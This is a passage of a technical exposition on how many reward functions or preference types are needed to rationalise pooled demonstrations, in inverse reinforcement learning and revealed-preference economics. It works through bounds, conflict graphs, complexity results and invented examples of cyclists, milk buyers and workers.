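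This test allows stopping costs to differ between environments, so passing it does not establish that one reward is enough. To test for a single cost function, the analyst must also require $q_m$ to be the same in every environment. In the example this means $L_1=L_2=L$, and the comparisons then hold only if $C_1-C_2$ is exactly $0.2L$. The inspector would then be indifferent between being careful and being quick, so one reward explains both strategies only if they tie, as with the courier's two routes. Setting the cost of every mistake to zero also satisfies the comparisons if $C_1=C_2$, so the analyst must exclude trivial costs here too.

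Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy illustrate the method with sequential hypothesis testing, in which the decision maker, like the inspector, gathers evidence before choosing between hypotheses. They also apply it to searching several locations for a hidden target. For hypothesis testing, they report estimating the misclassification costs with up to 95% accuracy by picking the costs that satisfy the inequalities by the widest margin, with a penalty term. This accuracy is not evidence that people or machines in general stop optimally. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy suggest applications to online advertising, radar jamming and medical diagnosis software.

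### One person counted as several rewards

A test of exponential discounting can fail because the person's tastes changed, because the person discounts in another way, or because the analyst made wrong assumptions about the person's information or access to credit. An analyst who responds to every failure by adding a reward will count all of these causes in $K_{\min}$ as differences in aims.

This happens with the courier who drove to the bridge, turned back and then went through the park. Under exponential discounting, explaining that trip requires two values of $w$, the dislike of traffic. Suppose instead that the courier has $w=0.5$ throughout, with $\gamma=0.9$ and a strong present bias of $\beta=0.2$. At the depot, the traffic is still a step away and crossing looks slightly better than the park, so the courier sets out for the bridge.

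At the bridge, the traffic is immediate, while $\beta$ shrinks the disutility of every later step. Crossing therefore has a perceived disutility of about 1.57, compared with about 1.49 for turning back and taking the park, so the courier turns back. If the courier has now learned that they will always give up at the bridge, they take the park instead of driving there again. An analyst who assumes exponential discounting would infer two different tastes for traffic from this trip, even though one explains all of it.

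Running several tests on the same person can help show where the model fails. Blow and colleagues recommend testing first with unrestricted multipliers and then adding the restrictions on timing. If the purchases pass GARP but fail Browning's condition, one utility function still explains what the person bought in each period, and a second reward would explain only the timing of their spending. Gauthier's results suggest that this is common, since timing was the larger source of failure in his data. The same approach works for pooled demonstrations. Any set of utility functions that explains them under exponential discounting also explains them with unrestricted multipliers, so removing the restrictions can never increase the number of functions needed. A large drop in that number suggests that differences in timing account for many of the apparent rewards.

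A test that is too lax does less harm to such a bound. Echenique and Tserenjigmid show that Blow and colleagues' test passes every three-period dataset a sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic consumer could produce, along with some that no such consumer could. A rejection therefore still rules out that model. If an analyst uses the test to decide which streams can share a utility function, the count may be too low, but it is still a valid lower bound on the number of utility functions such consumers need.

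## The fewest rewards as a covering problem

Given a test for whether several demonstrations could share a reward, finding $K_{\min}$ means dividing the demonstrations into the fewest groups that each pass the test. Ten demonstrations can already be grouped in 115,975 ways, so trying every grouping is infeasible for a real log. But when the reward is a weighted sum of features, geometry limits how demonstrations can conflict, and a few calculations can often give lower and upper bounds on $K_{\min}$.

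Suppose there are $d$ features, whose weights may have either sign. Let $\mu_k$ be the feature expectations of demonstration $k$ and $\mu_{kj}$ those of the $j$-th alternative open to that demonstrator. The comparison vector $a_{kj}=\mu_k-\mu_{kj}$ records what the demonstrator gained and gave up by rejecting that alternative. The weights that make the demonstration strictly better than every alternative are

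$$C_k=\{w:\ w\cdot a_{kj}>0\ \text{ for every alternative } j\}.$$

The list of alternatives is finite because it needs only deterministic policies. It leaves out policies with the same feature expectations as the demonstration, since they have the same expected return as the demonstration under every $w$. Each $C_k$ is a convex cone because positive multiples and sums of vectors in $C_k$ are also in $C_k$. We assume that no $C_k$ is empty.

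The inequalities are strict to exclude ties and the zero reward, which is feasible for any expert policy, as *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) notes. Without ties, people who chose from the same alternatives need a separate reward for each distinct outcome. The interesting case is therefore a pool of people who faced different alternatives, for instance because they started from different places.

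$K_{\min}$ is now the smallest number of weight vectors such that every $C_k$ contains at least one of them. A group of demonstrations is consistent if their sets $C_k$ share a point. $K_{\min}$ is then also the smallest number of consistent groups into which the pool can be divided. If a set of weight vectors covers the pool, assigning each demonstration to one vector that rationalises it produces consistent groups. Conversely, if the pool is divided into consistent groups, choosing one common vector for each group gives a set that covers the pool. Neither step needs the sets $C_k$ to be convex, so the equivalence also holds for the non-convex sets that truncated logs produce.

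To test a group, one can use a linear-programming solver to look for a $w$ with $w\cdot a_{kj}\ge1$ for every member and each of that member's alternatives. This is equivalent to requiring $w\cdot a_{kj}>0$, since any $w$ that makes all these products positive can be multiplied by a large enough number to make them all at least 1.

*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) uses a reduction to the classical set cover problem to find the fewest demonstrations that would teach a learner one demonstrator's reward, up to equivalent rewards. The formulation above instead uses rewards to cover demonstrations. It follows from the definition of $K_{\min}$ and is not a result from that paper.

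### Five cyclists

Five cyclists in five different towns each choose a ride. Rides have two features, distance and climbing, measured in comparable units, and a cyclist may like or dislike either. Only the direction of the weight vector matters, so an angle describes each cyclist's tastes. A cyclist at 0° likes distance and is indifferent to climbing, while a cyclist at 90° likes climbing and is indifferent to distance. A cyclist at 180° wants a short ride, and a cyclist at 270° wants a flat ride.

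Cyclist 1 turned down a flatter ride of the same length, which gives the comparison vector $(0,1)$, and a much shorter, slightly flatter one, which gives $(0.98,\,0.17)$. The first comparison requires an angle between 0° and 180°, and the second an angle between −80° and 100°. Together they leave the arc from 0° to 100°. The other cyclists' choices leave arcs of the same width, each starting 72° after the previous one.

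| Cyclist | Admissible directions | Could share a reward with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° to 100° | 2 or 5 |
| 2 | 72° to 172° | 1 or 3 |
| 3 | 144° to 244° | 2 or 4 |
| 4 | 216° to 316° | 3 or 5 |
| 5 | 288° to 28° | 4 or 1 |

Around the circle, stretches of 28° that suit two neighbouring cyclists alternate with stretches of 44° that suit only one. Three rewards are enough for all five cyclists, for example 86° for cyclists 1 and 2, 230° for cyclists 3 and 4, and 330° for cyclist 5. Ties do not affect this example, because any two arcs that do not overlap are separated by 44°.

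### One comparison per demonstration

Suppose each demonstration reveals only a single comparison, $w\cdot a_k>0$. Then two opposite rewards suffice, however many demonstrations there are. For each $k$, the weights with $w\cdot a_k=0$ form a hyperplane through the origin. Finitely many hyperplanes cannot fill the space, so some $w$ lies on none of them. This $w$ rationalises every demonstration with $w\cdot a_k>0$, and $-w$ rationalises the rest, which all have $w\cdot a_k<0$.

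*The MIN PFS problem and piecewise linear model estimation* (Amaldi and Mattavelli, 2002) states that any infeasible system of linear inequalities can be split into two feasible parts. We therefore cannot conclude from a log of choices between two routes, even a million of them, that more than two linear rewards are necessary.

The argument depends on $-w$ being in the class. If the weights must be non-negative, up to $d$ rewards may be necessary. There is never a need for more than $d$, because any comparison that non-negative weights can satisfy has a positive entry, and a reward for that entry's feature alone satisfies it. With three features, the comparison vectors $(1,-1,-1)$, $(-1,1,-1)$ and $(-1,-1,1)$ need three rewards, because no reward satisfies two of them. The first requires $w_1>w_2+w_3$ and the second $w_2>w_1+w_3$. Adding these gives $0>2w_3$, which is impossible when $w_3$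 is non-negative. The other pairs conflict in the same way.

Counting the rewards is difficult because most demonstrations reveal several comparisons, and one reward must satisfy all the comparisons in a demonstration. If the five cyclists' ten comparisons were separate demonstrations, two rewards in the opposite directions 40° and 220° would be enough, since each comparison is satisfied by one or the other. But each of these rewards satisfies only one of cyclist 2's two comparisons, so neither explains that cyclist's ride. The same is true for cyclist 5.

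### Conflicts that pairs do not show

An analyst might test every pair of demonstrations and treat the pool as consistent if all pairs pass. Three cyclists show why this can fail. One chose a longer ride with the same climbing, one chose more climbing over the same distance, and one chose a ride that was both shorter and flatter. Their comparison vectors are

$$(1,0),\qquad(0,1),\qquad(-1,-1).$$

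The weights $(1,1)$ satisfy the first two inequalities, $(1,-2)$ the first and third, and $(-2,1)$ the last two. No weights satisfy all three, since $w_1>0$ and $w_2>0$ contradict $-w_1-w_2>0$. The three cyclists therefore form a conflict set, meaning that no single reward rationalises the whole set but each smaller subset has a reward that rationalises it.

The number of features limits the size of conflict sets. Gordan's theorem says that a finite system $w\cdot a_i>0$ has no solution exactly when there are non-negative numbers $y_i$, not all zero, with

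$$\sum_i y_ia_i=0.$$

One direction is immediate, because multiplying this equation by a solution $w$ would make a sum of non-negative terms, at least one of them positive, equal to zero, which is impossible. If we scale the $y_i$ to sum to 1, the origin is a weighted average of the comparison vectors. By Carathéodory's theorem, a weighted average of any number of points in $d$ dimensions is also a weighted average of at most $d+1$ of them. So whenever a group of demonstrations is inconsistent, some set of at most $d+1$ of their comparison vectors is already contradictory. Those vectors come from at most $d+1$ demonstrations, so a conflict set, which contains no smaller inconsistent set, has at most $d+1$ members.

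This result is already published for single inequalities. Amaldi, Pfetsch and Trotter (2002), in *On the Maximum Feasible Subsystem Problem, IISs and IIS-hypergraphs*, recall that a minimal infeasible system in $n$ unknowns has at most $n+1$ inequalities. Bremner and Chen (2009), in *A Branch and Cut Algorithm for the Halfspace Depth Problem*, describe the same geometry for strict inequalities, where each minimal infeasible system corresponds to a minimal simplex around a point. The counting step above is enough to extend the bound to whole demonstrations.

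The limit is exact. The $d$ unit vectors and $(-1,\dots,-1)$ are inconsistent together because they sum to zero, but removing any one of them makes the rest consistent. With ten features, eleven demonstrations can therefore fail together even though every ten of them pass.

Fixing the sign of one weight reduces the limit to $d$, because the weights can then be scaled so that this one is 1 or −1, which leaves $d-1$ unknowns. The courier's reward had two features, but the weight on each step was −1 and only the dislike of traffic was unknown, so pairwise tests are enough for a pool of such couriers. The limit on the size of conflict sets also depends on convexity, so it no longer applies if a log stops early and a feasible set is a union of separate pieces.

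When a group fails the test, the solver can return multipliers $y_i$ of which at most $d+1$ are non-zero. The demonstrations with non-zero multipliers form an inconsistent set, and removing them one at a time for as long as the rest stay inconsistent leaves a conflict set. Finding the smallest conflict set is much harder. Amaldi and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee finding a minimal infeasible system whose size is within any constant factor of the smallest.

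### Lower bounds

Two demonstrations that conflict need different rewards, so if every two demonstrations in a set conflict, $K_{\min}$ is at least the size of the set. Among the five cyclists, 1 and 3 conflict, but each of the others can share a reward with at least one of them. The same holds for every other conflicting pair, so the largest such set has two members and this bound is 2.

With two features, $K_{\min}$ is at most one more than the size of the largest mutually conflicting set. To see this, choose any direction as the first reward and cut the circle there, so that the arcs that do not contain this direction become intervals on a line. Take the interval that ends first, place a reward just before its end, discard every interval that contains this reward, and repeat until none remain. Each interval that prompted a new reward starts after the previous one ends, so these intervals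 all conflict with one another. The number of rewards after the first is therefore at most the size of the largest mutually conflicting set. For the cyclists, $K_{\min}$ is 2 or 3.

With three features, the gap can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the third weight is set to 1 to fix the scale, and each demonstration confines the other two weights to a strip of the plane. If the strips run in different directions, every two of them cross. If they are also narrow enough and no three of their centre lines meet at a point, no three strips share a point. Every pair of demonstrations then passes the test, but a reward can rationalise at most two of them, so $n$ demonstrations need $n/2$ rewards, rounded up.

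A conflict graph combines all the pairwise results. It has a node for each demonstration and a line between each conflicting pair. Giving each consistent group its own colour ensures that no line joins two nodes of the same colour. The chromatic number, the fewest colours that allow this, is therefore a lower bound on $K_{\min}$. The cyclists' conflict graph is a ring, 1–3–5–2–4 and back to 1. Each colour can appear at most twice on a ring of five, so the graph needs three colours and $K_{\min}=3$.

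The graph records only conflicting pairs, so in the strip example it has no lines and its chromatic number is 1. If we also include larger conflict sets and require that none of them is all one colour, the minimum number of colours is exactly $K_{\min}$, because a group is consistent if and only if it contains no conflict set. Amaldi and colleagues study this structure for single inequalities and note that two colours are always enough there, which restates the result about opposite rewards.

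A third bound comes from allowing fractions of rewards. Give each consistent group $G$ a weight $\lambda_G\ge0$ and solve

$$\min\sum_G\lambda_G\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{G\ni k}\lambda_G\ge1\ \text{ for every demonstration } k.$$

An ordinary division into groups uses weights of 0 and 1, so the minimum cannot exceed $K_{\min}$. The dual programme gives each demonstration a weight $y_k\ge0$ and maximises the sum of these weights, subject to the weights in any consistent group summing to at most 1. The sum of any weights that meet this condition is a lower bound on $K_{\min}$, even if it is not the maximum.

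Giving each of the five neighbouring pairs of cyclists a weight of one half produces a fractional cover of size 2.5, because every cyclist belongs to two pairs. In the dual, each cyclist gets a weight of one half, which also totals 2.5. These weights are allowed because no consistent group has more than two members, so no group has a weight above 1. The fractional minimum is therefore 2.5. The number of rewards must be whole, so at least 3 are needed, and the cover found earlier uses 3.

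The dual also shows how this bound compares with the others. A weight of 1 on each member of a mutually conflicting set recovers the size of that set. A weight of $1/g$ on every demonstration, where $g$ is the size of the largest consistent group, gives $n/g$. The bound $n/g$ is correct for the strips and also detects the three-way conflict among $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, where it equals 1.5 and rounds up to 2.

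Using $n/g$ as a lower bound requires knowing that no consistent group is larger than $g$. If a quick search finds a consistent group of 40 in a pool of 200, that does not prove that five rewards are necessary, because the search may have missed a group of 80. If a solver proves that no consistent group exceeds 60, the bound is $200/60$, or 4 after rounding up. Mutually conflicting sets avoid this problem because any such set gives a valid bound, even if a larger one exists.

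All of these bounds remain valid if the analyst omits part of the pool or some of the alternatives that a demonstrator rejected. A subset of the pool never needs more rewards than the whole pool. Omitting alternatives enlarges $C_k$, which can lower the count but not raise it, and a suboptimality tolerance has the same effect on the count. When there are too many policies to list, a sample of alternatives therefore still gives a lower bound.

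### Upper bounds

Any division of the demonstrations into consistent groups gives an upper bound on the number of rewards needed. First-fit is a simple way to find one. It takes the demonstrations in some order, puts each into the first existing group that stays consistent with it, and starts a new group if there is none. In numerical order, cyclist 2 joins cyclist 1, cyclist 3 starts a group that cyclist 4 joins, and cyclist 5 fits in neither group, so it starts a third. First-fit uses three groups for these five cyclists whatever the order, because it never leaves two groups that could merge.

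Without cyclist 5, the number of rewards first-fit finds depends on the order in which it takes the cyclists. Two rewards are enough, one for cyclists 1 and 2 and one for cyclists 3 and 4. But if first-fit starts with cyclists 2 and 3, it puts them together, and cyclists 1 and 4 then need a group each, which makes three. Some order always gives the minimum, such as one that lists the members of an optimal division group by group, so it is worth trying many random orders and keeping the best result.

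Another method is to find the largest consistent group, remove it, and repeat with what is left. This can fail in the same way. Among the four remaining cyclists, the groups $\{1,2\}$, $\{2,3\}$ and $\{3,4\}$ are equally large, and removing $\{2,3\}$ first leads to three groups instead of two. Amaldi and Mattavelli give a similar example with four equations in two unknowns.

Removing the largest group does come with a guarantee, which it inherits from the standard analysis of set cover. If every step finds a truly largest group, the number of groups is at most

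$$1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1g$$

times the fractional bound, where $g$ is again the size of the largest consistent group in the pool. For the four cyclists this is $1.5\times2=3$, which the unlucky choice reaches. For a largest group of 100 demonstrations, the factor is about 5.2.

### Computing the exact number

If the bounds do not meet, one can compute $K_{\min}$ with an integer programme. Let $\bar K$ be the number of groups that first-fit used. For each possible group $g$ from 1 to $\bar K$, the unknowns are a weight vector $w_g$ with entries between −1 and 1, and a variable $u_g$ that is 1 if the group is in use and 0 otherwise. A further variable $z_{kg}$ is 1 if demonstration $k$ belongs to group $g$. The programme minimises $\sum_g u_g$ subject to

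$$\sum_g z_{kg}=1,\qquad z_{kg}\le u_g,\qquad a_{kj}\cdot w_g\ge\epsilon-M_{kj}(1-z_{kg}).$$

If demonstration $k$ is in group $g$, the last constraint requires it to score higher than alternative $j$ under the group's reward, by at least a small margin $\epsilon$. Otherwise, the constant $M_{kj}$ removes this requirement. Setting $M_{kj}$ to $\epsilon$ plus the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $a_{kj}$ makes it large enough to do so.

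Bremner and Chen use constraints of the same kind, with a single weight vector, to find the fewest inequalities whose removal leaves a consistent system. With one binary variable per demonstration instead of one per inequality, their programme finds the largest consistent group of demonstrations. The constraints use $\epsilon$ to stand in for a strict inequality. For integer data, Bremner and Chen derive a distance guaranteed to be small enough for setting $\epsilon$, but it shrinks so fast with the dimension that they call it impractical at around 20 dimensions and use a very small number instead. With 20 features and entries of up to 10, their formula gives a distance of about $10^{-37}$, far below the precision of ordinary solvers.

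When counting rewards, setting $\epsilon$ too large is more dangerous than setting it too small, because it can make consistent groups look inconsistent. If the cyclists' comparison vectors have length 1, an $\epsilon$ of 0.2 gives the correct answer of three. With 0.35, no two cyclists can share a reward and the programme returns five, which is no longer a lower bound on the number of rewards needed.

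The programme also gives the solver a poor starting point. If the variables may take fractional values, setting every $w_g$ to zero and spreading each demonstration evenly over the groups satisfies the constraints at a total of 1. The solver has to raise this to 3 by branching, whereas the fractional covering programme starts at 2.5. It helps to add the conflict sets as constraints. If $Q$ is a conflict set, no group can contain all of it, so

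$$\sum_{k\in Q}z_{kg}\le(|Q|-1)\,u_g.$$

For the cyclists, adding these constraints for the five conflicting pairs raises the starting value from 1 to 2.

Generating conflict sets only as they are needed avoids $\epsilon$ and $M$ altogether. Bremner and Chen describe a method of Parker's that does this for the problem of removing the fewest inequalities, and it adapts easily to grouping. The method starts with an empty list of known conflict sets. At each stage it finds the fewest groups such that none contains a whole set from the list, then tests each group with a linear programme. If a group fails, the method extracts a conflict set from it, adds this to the list and regroups. If all pass, their number is $K_{\min}$. The cyclists start in a single group, which fails, and the method can stop only when the conflicts it has found rule out two groups. Every conflict on the list is real, so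 the number of groups at each stage is a lower bound on $K_{\min}$, which an analyst who runs out of time can still report.

### Splitting a linear system into feasible parts

Amaldi and Mattavelli studied the general form of this problem, which they call MIN PFS. The task is to split a system of linear equations that has no solution into the fewest subsystems that each have one. They wanted to fit data with several linear models when one is not enough. For example, the points in a digital image may lie on a few straight lines. Each point gives an equation in the unknown parameters of its line, and a consistent group of equations corresponds to a set of points on the same line.

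They prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether two subsystems are enough. The proof starts from a list of positive whole numbers $s_1,\dots,s_m$ and the question whether it can be split into two halves with equal sums, a classic NP-complete problem. Take one unknown $x_i$ for each number and write down the equations

$$\sum_i s_ix_i=0,\qquad x_i=1,\qquad x_i=-1\quad\text{for each } i.$$

Since $x_i=1$ and $x_i=-1$ contradict each other, each of two feasible subsystems must contain exactly one of them for every $i$. The subsystem that also contains the first equation then has a solution of 1s and −1s, whose signs split the list into two parts with equal sums. Conversely, any such split gives two feasible subsystems. For example, the solution $(1,1,-1)$ splits the list 1, 2, 3. The list 1, 1, 3 has no such split, so its equations need three subsystems.

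Three subsystems are always enough, one for the first equation, one for the 1s and one for the −1s. An algorithm that always returned fewer than 3/2 times the minimum number of subsystems would return two whenever two suffice, and so would solve the original problem. Amaldi and Mattavelli conclude that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee this unless P = NP.

Whether this applies to rewards depends on the type of inequality. Separate inequalities are easy, since two groups always suffice. But Amaldi and Mattavelli also replace each equation with a pair of inequalities,

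$$b_k-\epsilon\le a_k\cdot x\le b_k+\epsilon,$$

which must stay in the same group, and they note that the hardness proof extends to such pairs. Geometrically, each pair confines $x$ to a slab, like the strips in the earlier example.

We can turn these pairs into demonstrations by adding a weight $t$ and looking for rewards of the form $w=(tx,\,t)$. The two inequalities then become comparisons with the vectors $(a_k,\,\epsilon-b_k)$ and $(-a_k,\,b_k+\epsilon)$. These vectors sum to $(0,\,2\epsilon)$, so any reward that satisfies both comparisons has $t>0$, and dividing its other weights by $t$ gives a solution $x$. A tiny increase in $\epsilon$ makes the inequalities strict without changing which groups are consistent. A demonstrator who rejects two alternatives in a one-step choice can produce any two comparison vectors. It follows that the result about pairs also holds for demonstrations.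 Even if every demonstration reveals just two comparisons, it is NP-hard to decide whether two rewards suffice, or to guarantee a count within any factor below 3/2 of $K_{\min}$.

The proof needs a number of features that grows with the problem. With few features, listing the possible rewards is realistic. All weights that satisfy the same comparisons rationalise the same demonstrations, and $N$ comparisons divide the space of weights into at most

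$$2\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{i}$$

regions. For the cyclists' ten comparisons this is 20. For 1,000 comparisons it is about a million with three features and more than $10^{21}$ with ten. A general escape from this growth is unlikely. Bérczi, Göke and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Infeasibility of Linear Systems*, cite a proof by Giannopoulos, Knauer and Rote that finding a consistent group of a given size is W[1]-hard in the number of unknowns plus that size, even for equations. Under standard assumptions, this rules out algorithms in which these two numbers affect only a constant factor and not the power to which the size of the data is raised.

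The interpretation of a large count also depends on the number of features. Amaldi and Mattavelli point out that if the equations are in general position, any $n$ of them in $n$ unknowns are consistent and no larger group is, so the minimum number of consistent groups is the number of equations divided by $n$. Demonstrations that each confine the weights to a thin slab can behave in the same way. A pool of 200 might need 100 rewards with three features and about 22 with ten, even though the demonstrators' aims don't fall into groups in either case.

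### Greedy algorithms in practice

To find a partition quickly, Mattavelli and Amaldi, in *Estimating Piecewise Linear Models Using Combinatorial Optimization Techniques*, proposed repeatedly removing as large a group as possible. Finding the largest group is itself hard, so their algorithm searches for a large one. It starts from an arbitrary parameter vector and takes the pairs of inequalities one at a time, moving the vector towards each pair's slab if it lies outside. A "temperature" that falls during the search makes the moves towards distant slabs smaller and smaller, because such moves would probably spoil pairs that the vector already satisfies.

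In their 2002 paper, Amaldi and Mattavelli report that this method always found the correct lines in synthetic images with ten random segments and a lot of noise. Bemporad, Garulli and colleagues had less success with it in *A Bounded-Error Approach to Piecewise Affine System Identification*. They generated 1,000 data points from a system with four linear submodels and ran the algorithm 1,000 times. It extracted 12 to 22 groups per run, and 18 on average.

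They made two changes. First, late in each search, their version replaces the best vector so far with the one that minimises the largest error on the data already fitted, so the replacement still fits all of those data and may fit more. Second, whenever the algorithm extracts a new group, it checks whether the new vector would have fitted more of the data available at some earlier step than the vector chosen there. If so, it returns to that step and uses the new vector instead. On the same data, this version extracted 4 to 7 groups, averaging 5, and took slightly less time. Each group after the fourth contained on average less than 0.3% of the data.

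Both versions give valid upper bounds on the same data, but the bounds average 18 for one and 5 for the other. A greedy count is therefore a poor estimate of how many rewards a pool needs unless a lower bound is close to it. The second change would not help with the four cyclists either. If the algorithm starts with cyclists 2 and 3, no later reward can rationalise more than two of the four, so the algorithm never goes back and still ends with three groups.

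Even a correct count of the groups may not determine their members. Bemporad and colleagues call a data point "undecidable" if it fits more than one of the extracted submodels, and they assign such points by looking at neighbouring points. All five cyclists are in a similar position. They can be divided into three consistent groups in five ways, each with two pairs and a different cyclist alone.

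## How economists have counted preference types

Economists first asked how many preferences it takes to explain one person's inconsistent choices. Surana (2025), in *How different are we?*, cites May (1954) and Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) for this problem. The 2002 paper, *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, looks for the fewest rankings that together explain every choice. Suppose a commuter takes the bus when only buses and trams are available, but takes the tram when a bicycle is also available. No single ranking explains both choices, because the first requires the bus to rank above the tram and the second requires the reverse. Two rankings explain them, one with the bus first and one with the tram first.

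Let $X$ be a set of $N$ alternatives. A choice function $c$ picks one alternative $c(A)$ from every menu $A$, where a menu is any non-empty subset of $X$. A collection of strict orderings explains $c$ if, for every menu $A$, at least one of the orderings ranks $c(A)$ above everything else in $A$. The size of the smallest such collection is $K_{\min}$ if each choice from a menu is a demonstration and the class contains every strict ordering.

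Kalai and colleagues show that $N-1$ orderings are always enough to explain a person's choices among $N$ alternatives. $N$ orderings are enough because each alternative can come first in one of them. The construction with one fewer uses an alternative $z$ that the person does not choose from the full set $X$. For each other alternative $x$, it includes an ordering with $x$ first and $z$ second. If the person chooses some $x$ other than $z$ from a menu, the ordering with $x$ first explains the choice. If the person chooses $z$, the menu cannot be $X$, so it leaves out some $x$, and the ordering that starts with that $x$ explains the choice.

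Kalai and colleagues show that the share of choice functions that need fewer than $N-1$ orderings tends to zero as $N$ grows. Ten alternatives already give 1,023 menus, and choices made at random from each menu have no pattern that a few orderings could capture. One would therefore expect a count close to $N-1$ from someone with no stable preferences.

Finding the minimum is hard here too. *The Computational Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2010) showed that the problem is intractable without restrictions on the choices or the menus, and that it is equivalent to a problem about graphs. *The computational complexity of rationalizing boundedly rational choice behavior* (Demuynck, 2011) proved that deciding whether two orderings are enough is NP-complete.

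### Five hundred households buying milk

Crawford and Pendakur (2013), in *How many types are there?*, asked the same question about a population. Their data record one purchase of different kinds of milk by each of 500 Danish households. A preference type is a group of households whose pooled purchases satisfy GARP, which by Afriat's theorem means that one increasing utility function rationalises them all. The smallest number of types that covers the sample is $K_{\min}$ when the households are the demonstrations and the increasing utility functions are the class of rewards.

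To illustrate what the method has to detect, suppose three households each buy one litre of milk from shops that charge different prices.

| Household | Bought | Price of whole | Price of semi-skimmed | Price of skimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whole | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | Semi-skimmed | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | Skimmed | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Household 1 spent 2 on whole milk when it could have bought semi-skimmed for 1. Household 2 bought semi-skimmed when skimmed was cheaper, and household 3 bought skimmed when whole was cheaper. The three purchases form a cycle of strict revealed preferences, so no increasing utility function rationalises all of them, and at least two types are needed. Two are enough because any two of the households can share such a function, since in each pair one household could not have afforded what the other bought.

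With 500 households, there are too many groupings to try them all, so Crawford and Pendakur find upper and lower bounds on the minimum number of groups. The simplest bounds from the previous section also apply here. In the milk example, at least two groups are needed for every group to satisfy GARP. The lower bound given by the largest set of mutually conflicting households is only one, because it doesn't account for the three-way conflict.

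For the Danish data, Crawford and Pendakur report that four or five types are needed to rationalise all 500 purchases, so the lower bound is four and the upper bound is five. They also find that no single utility function can explain more than about two-thirds of the households. That figure alone would prove only that at least two types are necessary, because two groups of up to 333 households could cover the sample. Castillo and Freer, in *Revealed Differences*, describe the Danish result as up to 12 types, but Crawford and Pendakur give four or five in their own abstract.

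Crawford and Pendakur call this number remarkably small for a sample of 500. It may be small because Danish households have similar tastes in milk, or because many of the purchases could not have conflicted with each other. If one household's budget line lies entirely inside another's, the poorer household could not have afforded anything on the richer household's line, so the two can share a utility function whatever they bought. Castillo and Freer make this point when they call the method a lower bound on heterogeneity. The count also assumes that every purchase was deliberate. Liang (2019) relaxes this assumption by allowing for errors in choice.

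### Conflicts as a graph

Cosaert (2019), in *What Types are There?*, replaced GARP with a condition on pairs, the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP). It requires that if person A could have afforded person B's bundle, then B could not have afforded A's. Cosaert draws a graph with a node for each person and a line between any two people who violate WARP together. This is the conflict graph from the previous section, with consumers instead of cyclists as nodes. Cosaert proves that the smallest number of types needed to remove all violations is the graph's chromatic number.

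In general, the chromatic number is only a lower bound on the number of types. The three milk buyers satisfy WARP in every pair, so their graph has no lines and its chromatic number is 1, although they need two types. With two goods, the chromatic number equals the number of types, because WARP is then sufficient for utility maximisation. Cherchye, Saelens and Tuncer credit the sufficiency result to Rose (1958) in *From unobserved to observed preference heterogeneity*.

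Cosaert applied the method to Dutch labour supply data. In the simplest model of labour supply, the two goods are free time and everything that money buys, and the wage is the price of free time. In another invented example, four workers each have 80 hours a week to divide between work and free time.

| Worker | Hourly wage | Other weekly income | Hours worked | Weekly spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
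| A | 10 | 400 | 50 | 900 |
| B | 20 | 0 | 20 | 400 |
| C | 15 | 200 | 50 | 950 |
| D | 10 | 0 | 30 | 300 |

B could have earned 1,000 by working 50 hours, which is more than A spent with the same free time. A could have had 600 to spend by working 20 hours, which is more than B spent. A and B conflict because each could have had the other's combination of spending and free time with money left over, but chose differently. B and C conflict for the same reason. A and C do not conflict, because A could not have afforded C's combination. The graph has two lines, A–B and B–C, so two types are enough, one containing A and C and the other containing B.

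Worker D could belong to either type. D's income is too low to afford what any of the others chose, so D's choice cannot contradict theirs. The data therefore determine the number of types but not who belongs to each. Cosaert uses cluster analysis to assign people to types, then uses the types to recover reservation wages, the lowest wages at which people would take a job. A single observation of someone who does not work reveals little about their reservation wage. If the analyst can treat them as sharing a utility function with people who faced other wages, those people's choices also become informative.

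### Do observed characteristics account for the types?

An analyst may also want to know whether the types match something already in the data, such as age or employment. Cherchye and colleagues measure this by splitting the sample by a characteristic $k$ and counting the types in each part. Let $\hat\tau$ be the number of types in the whole sample and $\tau_{k,l}$ the number among people with the $l$-th value of the characteristic. Their measure is

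$$\kappa_k=\frac{\sum_l\tau_{k,l}}{\hat\tau}.$$

Splitting the sample can't reduce the total number of types, because the types from the separate parts together cover the whole sample. No part needs more than $\hat\tau$ types, so $\kappa_k$ lies between 1 and the number of values the characteristic can take. A value of 1 means the split accounts for as much of the difference in preferences as it can.

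In their example, women and men have different preferences, and everyone of the same sex has the same preferences, so $\hat\tau=2$. Splitting by sex gives one type in each part and $\kappa=1$. If all the women are students, and some of the men have jobs while others do not, splitting by employment status also gives one type in each part, but there are three parts, so $\kappa=1.5$. The correct split, by sex, therefore has the lower $\kappa$, even though employment status also separates women from men.

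A characteristic with two values can score at most 2 and one with three can score up to 3, so scores are not fully comparable between characteristics with different numbers of values. Small parts also have fewer conflicts by chance. Cherchye and colleagues use subsampling to guard against overfitting and permutations to test whether a characteristic is unrelated to the choices. They apply the method to an experiment in which participants divided money between two products and time between leisure and work. Pairwise tests were enough in both settings because each had only two options.

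### Counting people who are not fully consistent

A household observed making only one purchase is always consistent with itself. Most people who make many choices violate GARP at some point, so no utility function rationalises all of their choices, and under an exact test they belong to no type.

Castillo and Freer therefore ask whether two people's choices are less consistent together than separately. They measure consistency mainly with Afriat's critical cost efficiency index. This is the largest fraction $e$ at which the choices satisfy GARP when a bundle counts as passed over only if it cost at most $e$ times what the person spent. The distance from rationality, $\rho$, is $1-e$. For the shopper in the opening section, who twice spent 3 when the other period's bundle cost 2, $e$ is $2/3$ and $\rho$ is $1/3$.

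If $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the records of two people, Castillo and Freer call them revealed different when

$$\rho(E_a\cup E_b)-\max\{\rho(E_a),\rho(E_b)\}>\varepsilon.$$

Suppose one person's distance is 0.05 and another's is 0.10. With $\varepsilon=0$, the two are revealed different if the distance of their combined choices is 0.15, but not if it is 0.10. As in Cosaert's method, the number of types is the chromatic number of a graph, here with an edge between every two people who are revealed different.

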